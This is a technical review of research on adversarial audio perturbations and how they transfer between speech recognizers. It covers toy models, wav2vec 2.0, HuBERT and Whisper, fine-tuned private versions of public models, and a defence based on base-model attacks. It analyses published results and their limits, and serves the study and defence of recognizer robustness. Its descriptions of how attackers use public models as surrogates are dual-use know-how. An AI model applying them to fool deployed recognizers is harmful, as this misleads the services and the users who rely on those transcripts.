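The effect of the MFCC is harder to isolate. The trainable layers that replaced it made the network more complex. According to earlier work that the study cites, greater complexity should reduce transfer, so the rise from 42% to 60% probably isn't a side effect of the extra weights. But the new layers also learn their own filters, and the experiment can't separate the effect of learning new filters from the effect of removing the fixed ones.

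With 30 words, both agreement between copies and transfer fell. Abdullah and colleagues argue that a five-point drop in agreement can't explain a 23-point drop in transfer, which seems right. But the additional words also differ from the digits in sound and length, so the number of words may not be the only cause.

### Four digits and the product rule

The last condition allows a rough test of the product rule (*p*<sup>*T*</sup> for *T* independent units). In the control, one digit transferred 42% of the time. For four digits, the rule predicts

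$$0.42^4 \approx 0.031$$

or about 3%, and the measured rate was 4%. A small positive correlation between the digits would easily account for the difference.

The agreement is encouraging, but it is only one comparison, and many explanations would predict a low transfer rate. The value of *p* also comes from different models. The researchers trained new copies on the four-digit recordings and didn't report how often a single digit transferred between them. If that rate was 45%, the rule gives 4.1%, but if it was 60%, the rule gives 13%, which doesn't match the result.

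The paper doesn't describe how the researchers chose the four-digit targets. If the original was "one nine one nine" and the target was "one nine one two", the attack had to change only one digit, which is presumably easier than changing four.

The number of possible outputs could also explain the drop in transfer. Four digits can form 9⁴ = 6,561 sequences, and transfer fell to 19% in the 30-word condition even though there was still only one word to get right. If transfer kept falling at that rate for each doubling of the number of outputs, it would be about 0.5% for 6,561. This is further from the measured 4% than the 3% predicted by the product rule, but two points are too few to extrapolate from for a fair comparison.

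The rule also predicts poorly on ordinary recordings. The copies in the control agreed on 92% of single digits, so if disagreements were independent across digits, agreement on four-digit sequences should be 0.92⁴, or 72%. The measured agreement was 86%. Either the researchers scored agreement digit by digit, or the new copies were more alike than the old ones, or their disagreements clustered in the same recordings. If the new copies were more alike, *p* from the control is the wrong number to use.

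A proper test would attack one set of models with sequences of one, two, three and four digits and record each digit's success separately. If digits succeed independently and *p* is 42%, the whole sequence should succeed 42%, 18%, 7% and 3% of the time. The intermediate lengths would be the most useful, because their expected success rates are far enough from zero to distinguish between explanations.

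### Ordinary performance as a predictor

Agreement between two recognizers on ordinary speech is easy to measure because it requires no attack, but in this study it did not reliably predict transfer. The control and the image version both had 92% agreement, but transfer was 42% in one and 19% in the other. The version without an RNN had slightly lower agreement than the control but more than twice its transfer.

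The two conditions with the lowest agreement had low transfer. Across the six conditions with figures, the correlation between agreement and transfer is 0.61, but with six points it would have to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. Adding the separate image network, with 89% agreement and 100% transfer, lowers the correlation to 0.36. The correlation between accuracy and transfer across the same six conditions is 0.25. Accuracy ranged only from 92% to 95%, so very inaccurate models might behave differently.

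Agreement is a weak guide here because the researchers attacked only inputs that all five copies handled correctly. Agreement on the unaltered inputs was therefore 100% in every condition, and the 4% to 99% range in transfer comes entirely from how the copies differed some distance away from those inputs.

The six conditions also differ in task and architecture, so agreement could still be useful for comparing several targets of the same design. Testing this would require comparing many pairs of models on the same task, which this study didn't do.

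### What this means for irregular boundaries

In the same pipeline, attacks on images transferred less often than attacks on speech, at 19% compared with 42%. Guo and colleagues expected speech models to have less regular decision boundaries than image models because each sound depends on its context. If that were so, attacks on images should have transferred better, all else being equal.

To feed a 128-by-128 image into a speech recognizer, the researchers laid its rows end to end in a list of 16,384 numbers, which put vertically adjacent pixels 128 places apart. The MFCC then treated this list as a sound and weighted its "frequencies" roughly as human hearing would. The low rate may reflect this odd treatment more than anything about images, so it is poor evidence that image boundaries are rougher than speech boundaries.

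The single-label condition is better evidence against Guo and colleagues' reasoning. It used real speech, with its dependence on context, and the transfer rate was 99%, so spoken input did not prevent transfer, at least for these small models. Transfer fell when a recognizer with an RNN had to produce a sequence.

The large effect of output type doesn't favour roughness over a simple count of units as the explanation, because the product rule would cut transfer even if the boundaries between letters were flat. Sequence output may still make the boundaries irregular, since a recognizer that spells words has many more than nine possible outputs, and their decision regions may be thin and twisted. The researchers can't rule this out because they didn't measure the distance to any boundary.

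Without the MFCC, transfer fell from 65% after 50 attack steps to 57% after 500, as if the attack had increasingly adapted to details of its surrogate. With the MFCC, transfer stayed about the same throughout. To explain the MFCC result, Abdullah and colleagues infer that the MFCC gives the model smoother boundaries, which make it more robust to transferred attacks. Guo and colleagues instead attribute poor transfer to irregular boundaries.

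Demontis and colleagues found that smoothing the target and smoothing the surrogate have opposite effects on transfer, which might reconcile the two accounts. In the 2022 study, however, every copy served as both target and surrogate, so smoothing could increase or decrease transfer overall. Without a measurement of roughness, the MFCC result supports neither account.

### Toy models and a single attack

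Because the attack had no fixed limit on loudness and the paper gives no signal-to-noise ratios, the changes may have been louder in some conditions than in others. Requiring 99% confidence doesn't remove this problem, because a single-label model and one that outputs a sequence may need different amounts of change to reach it. Repeating the experiment at equal loudness might well shrink some of the gaps in the table, but it seems unlikely to remove one as large as that between 4% and 99%.

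Abdullah and colleagues used one generic attack in the hope that their results would apply to other gradient-based attacks. That hope is reasonable, but they did not test an attack that combines several surrogates or one that adds noise at each step. They also trained without dropout to keep the models simple, so it is unclear how the effects would change in recognizers trained with it.

The extrapolation to real recognizers was the weakest part. English sentences average about 15 words, and the paper predicts that transfer will fall further at that length. If each word transferred independently at the control's rate of 42%, about two attacks in a million would succeed. The paper concludes that real recognizers will probably stay robust to targeted transfer, because they need the same features that reduce it, namely sequence output, large vocabularies and long sentences.

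That forecast failed almost at once, and Abdullah himself helped overturn it. In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) transferred targeted attacks on whole sentences to recognizers that had first learned from unlabelled speech, although the attacks still mostly failed on recognizers without such pretraining. The most easily fooled of the new targets had about a billion weights, about 4,000 times as many as the toy recognizer, so neither model size nor sentence length is enough to keep transfer near zero.

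## Transfer between independently trained recognizers

The forecast of near-zero targeted transfer was based on recognizers trained only on transcribed speech. Many newer ones begin with self-supervised learning, in which a network processes large amounts of untranscribed speech and learns to predict hidden stretches of it. Two well-known examples are wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. For each hidden stretch, wav2vec 2.0 picks the true sound from several candidates (a contrastive objective), whereas HuBERT predicts which cluster of similar sounds the stretch belongs to. Engineers then fine-tune the network on transcribed speech, usually as a CTC model. Whisper was instead trained on about 680,000 hours of transcribed audio.

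### Whole sentences at 30 decibels

In *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models*, a 2023 workshop paper, Olivier and colleagues made targeted adversarial examples on surrogate models and tested them on other self-supervised recognizers from the wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, Data2Vec and WavLM families. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB, the target models output the attacker's text with up to 80% accuracy, which identically trained copies of DeepSpeech had never done.

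The 80% is a best case, and it may count correct words rather than exactly matched sentences. If it does, and words succeed independently, only about 3.5% of 15-word sentences would be entirely correct (0.8¹⁵). That would be a failure for an attacker who needs every word, but it would still be far more than the two in a million that the toy recognizer's success rate implied for sentences of that length.

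Olivier and colleagues ran an ablation study, which changes one ingredient of training at a time, and identified self-supervised learning as a major cause of transfer. They argue that self-supervised models learn overlapping features, so a change that disturbs a feature in the surrogate will often disturb the same feature in the target. In the two-pixel experiment, by contrast, the classifiers relied on different clues.

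Overlapping features are a plausible explanation, but pretraining could also help attacks in other ways, such as by smoothing the surrogate's boundary or making the targets more sensitive to small changes. Whatever the reason, dependence on context doesn't prevent transfer in these large recognizers, and it didn't in the toy one either.

### Between wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT

More recent tests are mostly untargeted. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, studied an attack on live speech, where the attacker must alter words that the speaker hasn't said yet. They trained a network, the generator, to produce the change from the first one to four seconds of a recording, the transcript of that part, and a language model's guess at the next words. The change applies to a later three-second stretch, at 20 dB within that stretch.

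They trained generators against wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT, then gave the altered recordings to the other model without adjusting anything. Both models have a word error rate of about 2% on the unaltered LibriSpeech recordings. The table shows the error rates after the attack. In the first four rows, the change starts immediately after the part the attacker has heard. The last row, calculated from the full results, averages the eight settings in which the change starts half a second or a second later.

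| Speech heard first | Made and tried on wav2vec 2.0 | Made on wav2vec 2.0, tried on HuBERT | Made and tried on HuBERT | Made on HuBERT, tried on wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 35.6% | 19.1% | 21.2% | 12.0% |
| 2 seconds | 32.7% | 19.0% | 25.2% | 3.9% |
| 3 seconds | 22.7% | 11.6% | 14.6% | 7.4% |
| 4 seconds | 20.6% | 9.1% | 15.0% | 6.7% |
| Mean with a delay | 18.1% | 9.6% | 19.4% | 8.8% |

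The attacks transfer in both directions. Without a delay, those made on wav2vec 2.0 led to an average error rate of 14.7%, about twice the 7.5% for those made on HuBERT. Xie and colleagues suggest that wav2vec 2.0's contrastive objective produces features that are easy to separate with flat boundaries, and that HuBERT's clusters produce "more idiosyncratic decision boundaries". An attack on HuBERT would then exploit details that other models lack. They write that they have no definitive test of this conjecture.

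The evidence for the asymmetry is also weaker than the factor of two suggests. The asymmetry almost disappears with a delay, which is the more realistic case because the attack takes about 0.6 seconds to compute. Without a delay, both directions kept a similar share of the error rate on the surrogate at three of the four lengths, between 44% and 58%, so much of the gap at those lengths comes from the attacks on HuBERT being weaker to begin with. The shares differed greatly only at two seconds, at 58% and 15%.

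That 15% may be due to chance variation in training. When the attacker had heard two seconds, attacks transferred from HuBERT to wav2vec 2.0 gave error rates of 3.9% with no delay, 9.0% with a half-second delay and 12.0% with a one-second delay. The error rate rose even though a longer delay should make the attack harder, so differences between individual generators may be about as large as the asymmetry. Training each generator several times would show whether they are.

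The asymmetry also depends on how one counts errors. The figures in the table cover all the words in all the recordings, but Xie and colleagues also give the median error rate within the altered three seconds. Averaged over all 12 settings, that median is 33% for attacks made on wav2vec 2.0 and 35% for attacks made on HuBERT. The attacks made on HuBERT did more damage in seven of the 12 settings.

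In Olivier and colleagues' targeted attacks, by contrast, HuBERT-Large was the better surrogate, assuming that the columns of their tables are the surrogates (one caption says the rows are). If HuBERT's boundaries were idiosyncratic in general, it should have been a poor surrogate there too.

Testing the conjecture would require models that differ only in pretraining objective. One could pretrain several networks of the same design on the same speech, half with wav2vec 2.0's objective and half with HuBERT's, and fine-tune them identically. If HuBERT's objective makes boundaries idiosyncratic, two HuBERT-style networks with different random initializations should have less similar boundaries than two wav2vec 2.0-style networks. Measuring transfer to a third recognizer would be a useful further check, because the mismatch between two models is the same in both directions and can't by itself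 make one a better surrogate than the other.

### Does architecture block transfer?

Xie and colleagues also tested their recordings on Whisper-small, an encoder–decoder model with an error rate of about 4% on the unaltered speech. Attacks made on wav2vec 2.0 and those made on HuBERT each raised the error rate to 4.4% on average. Two variants were no more effective. One gave the generator the wav2vec 2.0 transcript of the coming words instead of a guess, and the other added a single fixed sound to every recording. The highest error rate in any setting was 5.3%. Xie and colleagues attribute the failure to Whisper-small's architecture, because changing the surrogate and the method made so little difference.

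This test can't isolate the effect of architecture because, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge, Whisper-small differs from the two CTC models in several ways. Its decoder can use the surrounding words to correct a damaged one. It computes a spectrogram first, whereas the other two take in the raw waveform. It was trained on far more transcribed speech, and its encoder can use the unaltered audio on both sides of the three-second stretch. Testing an encoder–decoder model trained on only a few hundred hours of transcribed speech would help separate the effect of the decoder from that of the training data.

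Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, did get attacks to transfer across the same architectural divide, in the opposite direction. They altered features of the recording instead of adding noise to the recording itself. A frozen copy of WavLM, a self-supervised speech model, extracted the features, and the attack changed them by at most 10% of their overall size. A vocoder, a network that turns features into sound, then rebuilt the speech. They optimized the features to raise Whisper-small's loss, without using the target models.

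Whisper-small's error rate rose from 4.75% to 75%. The same recordings gave error rates of 53% on Whisper-large, 42% on a wav2vec 2.0 CTC model and 40% on a HuBERT CTC model. For comparison, Xie and colleagues found clean error rates of about 2% for similar CTC models on LibriSpeech, which is also the source of these recordings. The two CTC models differ from Whisper-small in exactly the ways that Xie and colleagues list, so none of those differences is enough to block transfer in general.

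The two studies don't contradict each other, because one tested transfer from CTC models to Whisper and the other tested the reverse. Gradient alignment is the same in both directions, but Whisper may react less strongly to small changes in the audio than the CTC models. In that case, the failure on Whisper-small would show that it is hard to attack, but would be little evidence of how its boundaries lie relative to those of wav2vec 2.0.

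Other attacks have transferred to Whisper, including some made on a CTC model. *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (Jin, Su and colleagues, 2025) used DeepSpeech2 as the surrogate and Whisper-large-v3 as one of the targets. In its tests, Carlini and Wagner's attack gave an error rate of 51% on Whisper, but the changes were very loud, at about 9 dB. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, attacks made on the largest Speech2Text model raised Whisper-base's error rate from 4.5% to between 14% and 30% at 30 dB, depending on the method. Speech2Text is an encoder–decoder model like Whisper, so this result fits the idea that a shared architecture helps attacks transfer. It also shows that Whisper's training on varied audio doesn't protect it from quiet transferred changes.

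Two details make the result of Liao and colleagues harder to interpret. First, rebuilding speech with a vocoder may itself cause errors. The error rate was only 6.6% when they switched off the part of the optimization that attacks the recognizer, but this control appears to be for Whisper-small. The CTC models might make more errors on rebuilt speech, so each target needs the same control. Second, the attack was optimized only against Whisper-small, but it searched the features of WavLM, which belongs to the same broad family of self-supervised models as wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. These features probably resemble those of the CTC targets, which may be why the attack transferred so well. That would support the theory of overlapping features.

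### How large and how audible the changes were

The next table compares the untargeted results. It includes results from *Time Shuffle*, described below, in which Deng, Ye and colleagues made attacks on wav2vec 2.0 and tried them on two recognizers, Conformer and CRDNN. Ranges cover different methods or settings. A dash means that the study's tables give no clean error rate for that target.

| Study | Surrogate → target | Clean | Attacked | Size of the change |
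|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | wav2vec 2.0 → HuBERT | 2% | 5–19% | 20 dB, for 3 seconds |
| Xie and colleagues | HuBERT → wav2vec 2.0 | 2% | 4–12% | 20 dB, for 3 seconds |
| Xie and colleagues | wav2vec 2.0 → Whisper-small | 4% | 4–5% | 20 dB, for 3 seconds |
| Gao and colleagues | Speech2Text-large → Whisper-base | 4.5% | 14–30% | 30 dB |
| Jin and colleagues | DeepSpeech2 → Whisper-large-v3 | – | 31–78% | 8–15 dB |
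| Liao and colleagues | Whisper-small → Whisper-large | – | 53% | rebuilt speech |
| Liao and colleagues | Whisper-small → wav2vec 2.0 | – | 42% | rebuilt speech |
| Liao and colleagues | Whisper-small → HuBERT | – | 40% | rebuilt speech |
| Deng and colleagues | wav2vec 2.0 → Conformer | 2.0% | 11–25% | up to 3% of full amplitude |
| Deng and colleagues | wav2vec 2.0 → CRDNN | 2.9% | 13–30% | up to 3% of full amplitude |

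The sizes are hard to compare. Xie and colleagues altered only three seconds of each recording, but their error rates also count the words outside that stretch, which lowers the rates. Deng and colleagues capped the change to each sample at 0.03, nearly nine times the cap of 0.0035 with which Gao and colleagues reached a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB. An attack that changed every sample by the full 0.03 could lower that ratio to about 11 dB.

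A signal-to-noise ratio would be misleading for rebuilt speech because a vocoder can shift the waveform slightly in time, and subtracting the original then leaves a large difference that nobody would hear. Liao and colleagues instead report speech quality scores and a listening test, in which ten volunteers compared original and altered clips and judged 86% of the pairs indistinguishable. When volunteers transcribed the altered speech, their error rate was 5.5%, so the words were still clear to people.

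The audio quality can be roughly compared with that of Jin and colleagues, because both studies used NISQA, a network that rates how natural speech sounds on a scale from 1 to 5. The speech rebuilt by Liao and colleagues scored 3.5, against 3.7 for the originals. The altered recordings of Jin and colleagues scored between 1.7 and 2.7, and their measures don't include a listening test. Some of the errors on Whisper-large-v3 may therefore come from audio that a person would also struggle to follow.

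Audible damage doesn't explain the success of the rebuilt speech. Liao and colleagues also used Whisper-small to create several attacks that add noise to the waveform. Some of these sounded much worse, with NISQA scores of about 2.5, yet most transferred poorly to the CTC models. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because they chose the settings for each method that most degraded the surrogate's performance, and those settings may not transfer best.

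### Shared acoustic features

If overlapping features make attacks transfer, attacks aimed at features that many models share should transfer better. Jin and colleagues tested this by extending three existing attacks. They passed a real recording of the attack's target sentence through a low layer of WavLM, then optimized the altered recording so that its features would also resemble those of the real one.

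Carlini and Wagner's attack gives the cleanest comparison, because the addition barely changed the loudness or the quality score. The share of successful attacks rose from 29.5% to 60% of 200 recordings on Whisper-large-v3, from 12.5% to 38.5% on Alibaba's service, and from 26% to 62% on iFlytek's. The error rate on the surrogate fell slightly, from 113% to 110%, so the damage to the surrogate did not predict the damage to the other systems.

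Features from low layers, which represent basic sound patterns, helped more than features from high layers, which are closer to words. Jin and colleagues conclude that low-level patterns are more consistent across recognizers. They also write that their examples end up further from the other models' decision boundaries. Their results are compatible with that, but they measured error rates rather than distances.

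In a 2026 AAAI paper, Deng and colleagues used a different method to look for shared features. They cut each phoneme into short pieces and shuffled the pieces, but kept the phonemes in order. The table gives the word error rates.

| Recording | wav2vec 2.0 | Conformer | CRDNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Phonemes cut into three | 20% | 24% | 47% |
| Phonemes cut into five | 20% | 30% | 59% |

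They describe this as the first two models keeping 71% to 81% of their performance, and conclude that speech models rely mainly on very short patterns in the sound. Wav2vec 2.0 still gets four words in five right, which is surprising, but its errors also rose tenfold, so the order of sounds within a phoneme clearly matters. They report no speech recognition results for shuffling longer segments, so their claim about longer patterns is based on tests of speaker verification and keyword spotting.

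The differences between the columns are just as relevant to transfer. The three models do almost equally well on ordinary speech, yet CRDNN makes two to three times as many errors as wav2vec 2.0 on the same shuffled recordings. Models with similar clean error rates can therefore react very differently to the same change, even when no attacker chose it to exploit a particular model.

Deng and colleagues then built the shuffling into an attack on wav2vec 2.0 by adding gradients from several shuffled copies at each step. Shuffling raised the attack's error rate from 12% to 25% on Conformer and from 16% to 26% on CRDNN. This may be because the attack concentrates on short patterns that the models share. Averaging over altered copies could also help by smoothing out peculiarities of the surrogate, as random noise does. An attack that added noise reached error rates of 17% and 19% on the two models,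 but it also did much less damage to wav2vec 2.0, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

Xie and colleagues also tested a simpler attack, a single fixed sound optimized on wav2vec 2.0 and added to every recording. On HuBERT it produced an average error rate of 8.5%, compared with 11.3% for changes tailored to each recording. Bumps in the boundary near one recording can't explain why the same sound works on hundreds of others, so much of the transfer between these two models must come from weaknesses they share across many recordings.

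Shared pretraining doesn't seem necessary for untargeted transfer. Conformer and CRDNN are ordinary supervised recognizers, and attacks made on wav2vec 2.0 raised their error rates several times over. Shared pretraining may matter more for targeted attacks, which have to produce every word the attacker chose. Fine-tuned copies of one public model are a more extreme case of shared pretraining, since they start from the same weights.

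### What varies for the same two models

The transfer rate between two models depends on which one the attack was made on. Gao and colleagues tested five models in every combination. With an attack that carries momentum from one step to the next, at 30 dB on LibriSpeech, examples made on Whisper-tiny raised the error rate of the smallest Speech2Text model from 3.7% to 27%, while examples made on that model raised Whisper-tiny's from 6.0% to only 16%. With the largest Speech2Text model, the stronger direction was reversed. Examples made on Whisper-tiny raised its error rate from 3.1% to 18%, and examples made on it raised Whisper-tiny's to 27%. Neither Whisper nor Speech2Text is therefore consistently the better surrogate.

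The choice of attack can matter as much. When transferred from the largest Speech2Text model to Whisper-base, a standard attack gave 14%, and one that concentrates on the parts of the recording that contain speech gave 30% with the same limit on the change to each sample.

An attack that does more damage to the surrogate doesn't always transfer better. In tests by Deng and colleagues, a basic attack raised the error rate of the surrogate, wav2vec 2.0, to 144% but Conformer's to only 12%. Another attack, which varies the audio's scale as it runs, reached 55% on wav2vec 2.0 and 22% on Conformer. The relative vulnerability of the targets can also change with the attack. The second attack did equal damage to Conformer and CRDNN, while a third, based on conjugate gradients, produced error rates of 17% on Conformer and 30% on CRDNN.

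Transfer also varies between recordings. In the strongest transfer from wav2vec 2.0 to HuBERT, the error rate rose by at least ten percentage points in only 51% of the recordings. Xie and colleagues found sentences of 6 to 15 words more vulnerable than longer ones. They suggest, for their attacks in general, that a recognizer can use the context in a long sentence to recover. A simpler reason is that the altered stretch always lasts three seconds, so it covers a smaller share of a long recording.

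Transfer also depends on the dataset. Gao and colleagues transferred the speech-focused attack from the small to the medium Speech2Text model, with the same limit on how much the attack could change the recordings in both datasets. The error rate rose from 3.3% on clean recordings to 49% on LibriSpeech, and from 4.4% to 35% on LJSpeech, which has a single reader.

Finally, whether an attack counts as having transferred depends on the criterion for success. Jin and colleagues designed their attacks to produce a chosen sentence, but on the target models they counted an attack as successful if more than half of the characters differed from the original transcript. By this rule, one of the older attacks succeeded on Whisper-large-v3 in only 10.5% of the recordings, although the word error rate was 31%. The success rate would have been much higher if any wrong word had been enough, and probably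 close to zero if the chosen sentence had been required. Jin and colleagues leave better targeted transfer to future work.

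## Transfer from a public model to its fine-tuned versions

Many organizations build a speech recognizer by downloading a public model such as Whisper, fine-tuning it on recordings in their own language or field, and keeping the result private. Anyone can inspect the original weights, so an attacker can use the public model as an unusually close surrogate for the private one. In a preprint from October 2026, Nafez and colleagues measured how well attacks transfer from public models to versions fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic.

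### The attack

The attacker has the public model, called the base model, and never queries the private one. She makes untargeted adversarial examples on the base model in 50 steps and tries them on the fine-tuned one. The researchers keep the signal-to-noise ratio at 27 dB or higher by capping the change to each sample:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \sqrt{\frac{P_x}{10^{2.7}}}$$

Here *P<sub>x</sub>* is the average power of the recording. At the limit, the change has about 1/500 of the power of the speech. A listener may hear it as a faint hiss in the pauses, but the words remain clear.

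This is louder than the 35 to 45 dB at which *There is more than one kind of robustness* reports successful attacks on Whisper. An attacker at 27 dB can move a recording 2.5 times as far as one at 35 dB, so many of these examples probably land far enough past the base model's boundary that small bumps in it don't matter.

The experiment used four public models from three families: Whisper Medium, Whisper Large V3 Turbo, a multilingual wav2vec 2.0, and MMS, a CTC model that covers more than 1,000 languages. The researchers fine-tuned each on about 30 hours of speech per language from Common Voice, a public collection of short recordings by volunteers, and tested it on about four hours.

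### How much of the attack survived

The mean word error rate of the 12 fine-tuned models rose from 16.4% on clean recordings to 92.6% under attack. Background chatter at 15 dB, which has about 16 times the power of the attack, raised the error rates of three of the Polish models by only 3 to 10 percentage points, so loudness alone can't explain the attack's effect. The attack must change the audio in directions to which both the base model and its fine-tuned version are unusually sensitive.

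The table compares the error rates of each fine-tuned model and its base model on the same altered recordings. The percentage in brackets is the ratio of the two.

| Public model | Polish | Portuguese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 86.2 / 102.0 (85%) | 109.9 / 117.2 (94%) | 105.1 / 124.9 (84%) |
| MMS | 84.0 / 104.7 (80%) | 97.9 / 171.0 (57%) | 97.3 / 136.4 (71%) |
| Whisper Medium | 86.7 / 118.1 (73%) | 83.6 / 147.9 (57%) | 110.0 / 164.2 (67%) |
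| Whisper Large V3 Turbo | 68.4 / 128.0 (53%) | 75.8 / 158.6 (48%) | 106.1 / 158.4 (67%) |

The highest and lowest ratios are both in Portuguese, where the wav2vec 2.0 model kept 94% of its base model's error rate and Whisper Large V3 Turbo kept 48%.

Part of that gap may come from Whisper's decoder, which can drift into fluent text unrelated to the recording. In one example, it transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a train arriving ten minutes late as a subtitle credit followed by thanks for watching. An error rate of 158.6% means at least 59 inserted words for every 100 spoken, and the length of such runaway text is a poor measure of where the boundary is. Capping the averages at 100% would give ratios of 76% for Turbo and 100% for wav2vec 2.0. However, the character error rates, which stay below 100%, give ratios of 47% and 95%, so runaway text probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

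Improvement on ordinary speech doesn't explain the gap either. Fine-tuning lowered the error rate on ordinary Portuguese speech from 30.0% to 19.8% for wav2vec 2.0 and from 16.9% to 12.6% for Turbo, so wav2vec 2.0 improved more but also kept more of its base model's weakness. The wav2vec 2.0 base model could already transcribe all three languages, so it must have had earlier training on transcribed speech. If that training used similar recordings, fine-tuning may have changed the model less.

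Nafez and colleagues say the transferred attacks are nearly as strong as direct ones. But they don't report direct attacks on the undefended fine-tuned models, so the claim rests on comparisons with the base model's error rate. A ratio of 48% could mean that the two models' boundaries differ, or that the fine-tuned model is harder to fool in every direction.

### A thousand hours of Polish

To test whether 30 hours of speech is too little to move a model's boundaries, the researchers fine-tuned Whisper Medium and wav2vec 2.0 on 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech, in a single pass. They tried the attack built on the base model after 30 hours of training and then every 100 hours. The error rate on clean speech fell steadily, but the error rate under attack fell by only 4 to 5 percentage points and was still about 82% at the end.

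Fine-tuning on much smaller datasets gave similar results. With less than three hours of fine-tuning data per language, Whisper Medium's error rate under attack was 72% of the base model's for Finnish and 60% for Vietnamese. Both figures are within the range for the same model fine-tuned on 30 hours of Polish, Portuguese or Arabic.

The paper concludes that the vulnerability is fundamental, but two models and one language are too little evidence for that. The hours of speech used for fine-tuning are also an imperfect measure of how much a model has changed. The main experiments used a small learning rate, and the paper doesn't report how far the weights moved. If they moved very little, the decision boundaries probably stayed close to where they were.

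### Does the common ancestor matter?

An attack developed on Whisper might also work on a fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 model. Nafez and colleagues don't report such a test, so their results don't show how much of the transfer comes from a shared base model and how much from a general weakness of speech recognizers.

An earlier paper, *Characterizing the adversarial vulnerability of speech self-supervised learning* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), included such a control. It built recognizers by training a small network on top of a frozen wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT. The attacker knew nothing about the small network and tried to move the frozen model's internal features as far as possible. Both recognizers transcribed the unaltered test recordings perfectly.

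| Recognizer built on | Attack made on the same model | Attack made on the other model | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 19.2% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| HuBERT | 26.8% | 1.9% | 0.05% |

Attacks on the shared model caused 3 to 14 times as many word errors as attacks on the unrelated one. Freezing leaves the public weights unchanged, so this case is easier for the attacker than fine-tuning.

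Research on images suggests the same. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports on 352 classifiers fine-tuned from 21 families of public models. Knowing the public weights helped an attacker about as much as knowing everything else about how the target was made. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, compared otherwise matched pairs of detectors that had the same or different kinds of pretraining. The success rate of one of their two attacks was 21 percentage points higher when both detectors had the same kind.

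### A defence that changes the slope

Nafez and colleagues also tried to stop the transfer, and their defence doubles as an experiment on smoothness. Standard adversarial fine-tuning attacks the current version of the private model at each training step and teaches it to transcribe the altered recording correctly. For small changes, this amounts to minimizing

$$L_t(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla L_t(x)\|$$

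where *L<sub>t</sub>* is the private model's loss. (The type of norm depends on how one limits the change.) The second term penalizes a steep slope in any direction.

The first part of the new defence uses attacks made on the fixed base model instead. If *u<sub>b</sub>* is the direction of such an attack, the objective becomes

$$L_t(x) + \varepsilon\,\nabla L_t(x) \cdot u_b(x)$$

Now only the slope along *u<sub>b</sub>* matters. The private model can stay steep in other directions, as long as its gradient is poorly aligned with the base model's attack.

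The second part uses attacks that mix both models' gradients. Over the ten steps of each training attack, the private model's share of the mix rises from 5% to 50%. This should find changes that work on both models.

The third part is latent Jacobian regularization, a penalty on how far an attack moves the private model's internal representation:

$$R = \frac{1}{d}\,\big\|h_t(x+\delta) - h_b(x)\big\|_2^2$$

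Here *h<sub>t</sub>*(*x* + δ) is the private encoder's output for the altered recording, *h<sub>b</sub>*(*x*) is the base encoder's output for the original, and *d* is the number of values in each. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the encoder's output with respect to the recording. The method never computes this matrix in training, but for a small δ the movement is approximately the Jacobian times δ, so a smaller movement means the output changes less steeply in the direction of the attack.

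The complete loss is

$$L_t(x) + 4\,L_t(x+\delta) + 2.5\,R$$

with δ chosen at random, with equal odds, from the base-model attack and the mixed attack. Averaged over all 12 combinations of model and language, standard adversarial fine-tuning lowered the attacked error rate from 92.6% to 42.8%, and the full method lowered it to 27.8%. The clean error rate rose from 16.4% to 20.3% and 18.9%, respectively.

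These figures may be slightly too favourable to the full method. An attack that also varied the recording at each step, for example by shifting or filtering it, did 1 to 3 percentage points more damage in all six settings where the researchers tried it.

### What each part contributed

The next table gives mean word error rates, calculated from the results for three models (all but Turbo) in Polish and Portuguese. For the last column, the attacker fine-tuned her own surrogate with the defence, using audiobook recordings instead of the private data.

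| Fine-tuning method | Clean | Attack from base model | Attack from defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13% | 91% | – |
| Standard adversarial | 17% | 38% | 45% |
| Base-model attacks | 15% | 23% | 57% |
| Base-model attacks and penalty | 15% | 21% | 56% |
| Base-model and mixed attacks | 16% | 27% | 44% |
| Full method | 16% | 24% | 43% |

Training on base-model attacks accounted for most of the improvement against the base model. The mixed attacks improved results against the surrogate but slightly worsened them against the base model. The penalty lowered the error rate slightly in every comparison.

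The penalty's limited effect suggests that smoothness is not the most important factor. The penalty reduced the squared movement of the Polish wav2vec 2.0 model's representation by 90%, but the error rate under attack fell only from 26.5% to 24.8%. In Polish Whisper Medium, the squared movement fell by only 66%, yet the error rate fell more, from 28.4% to 24.2%. Doubling the penalty's weight from 2.5 to 5 lowered these error rates by only another 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points, respectively.

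The paper describes its 12 movement figures as averages of squared movements, but all of them are squares of whole numbers (438,244 is 662², for example). The researchers may have averaged the movements first and squared the result, which would give less weight to the recordings that moved furthest.

Another comparison suggests that smoothing accounted for only part of the penalty's small benefit. The researchers tried a version that pulls the altered recording's representation towards the private model's own representation of the original, rather than the base model's. This version, which penalizes only movement, achieved 35% to 47% of the improvement, and the rest came from using the base model as the reference. Keeping the private encoder close to the base encoder on ordinary speech therefore didn't make it share more of the base model's weaknesses.

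How much an attack moves a representation matters only in relation to the distance to the boundary. Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, measured both for models that assign one label to a recording, such as a keyword or an emotion. Each model applied a linear classifier to features from a frozen speech model, so the researchers could calculate the distance *m* from a representation *z* to the nearest boundary exactly. An attack cannot change the label if

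$$\|z(x+\delta) - z(x)\| < m(x)$$

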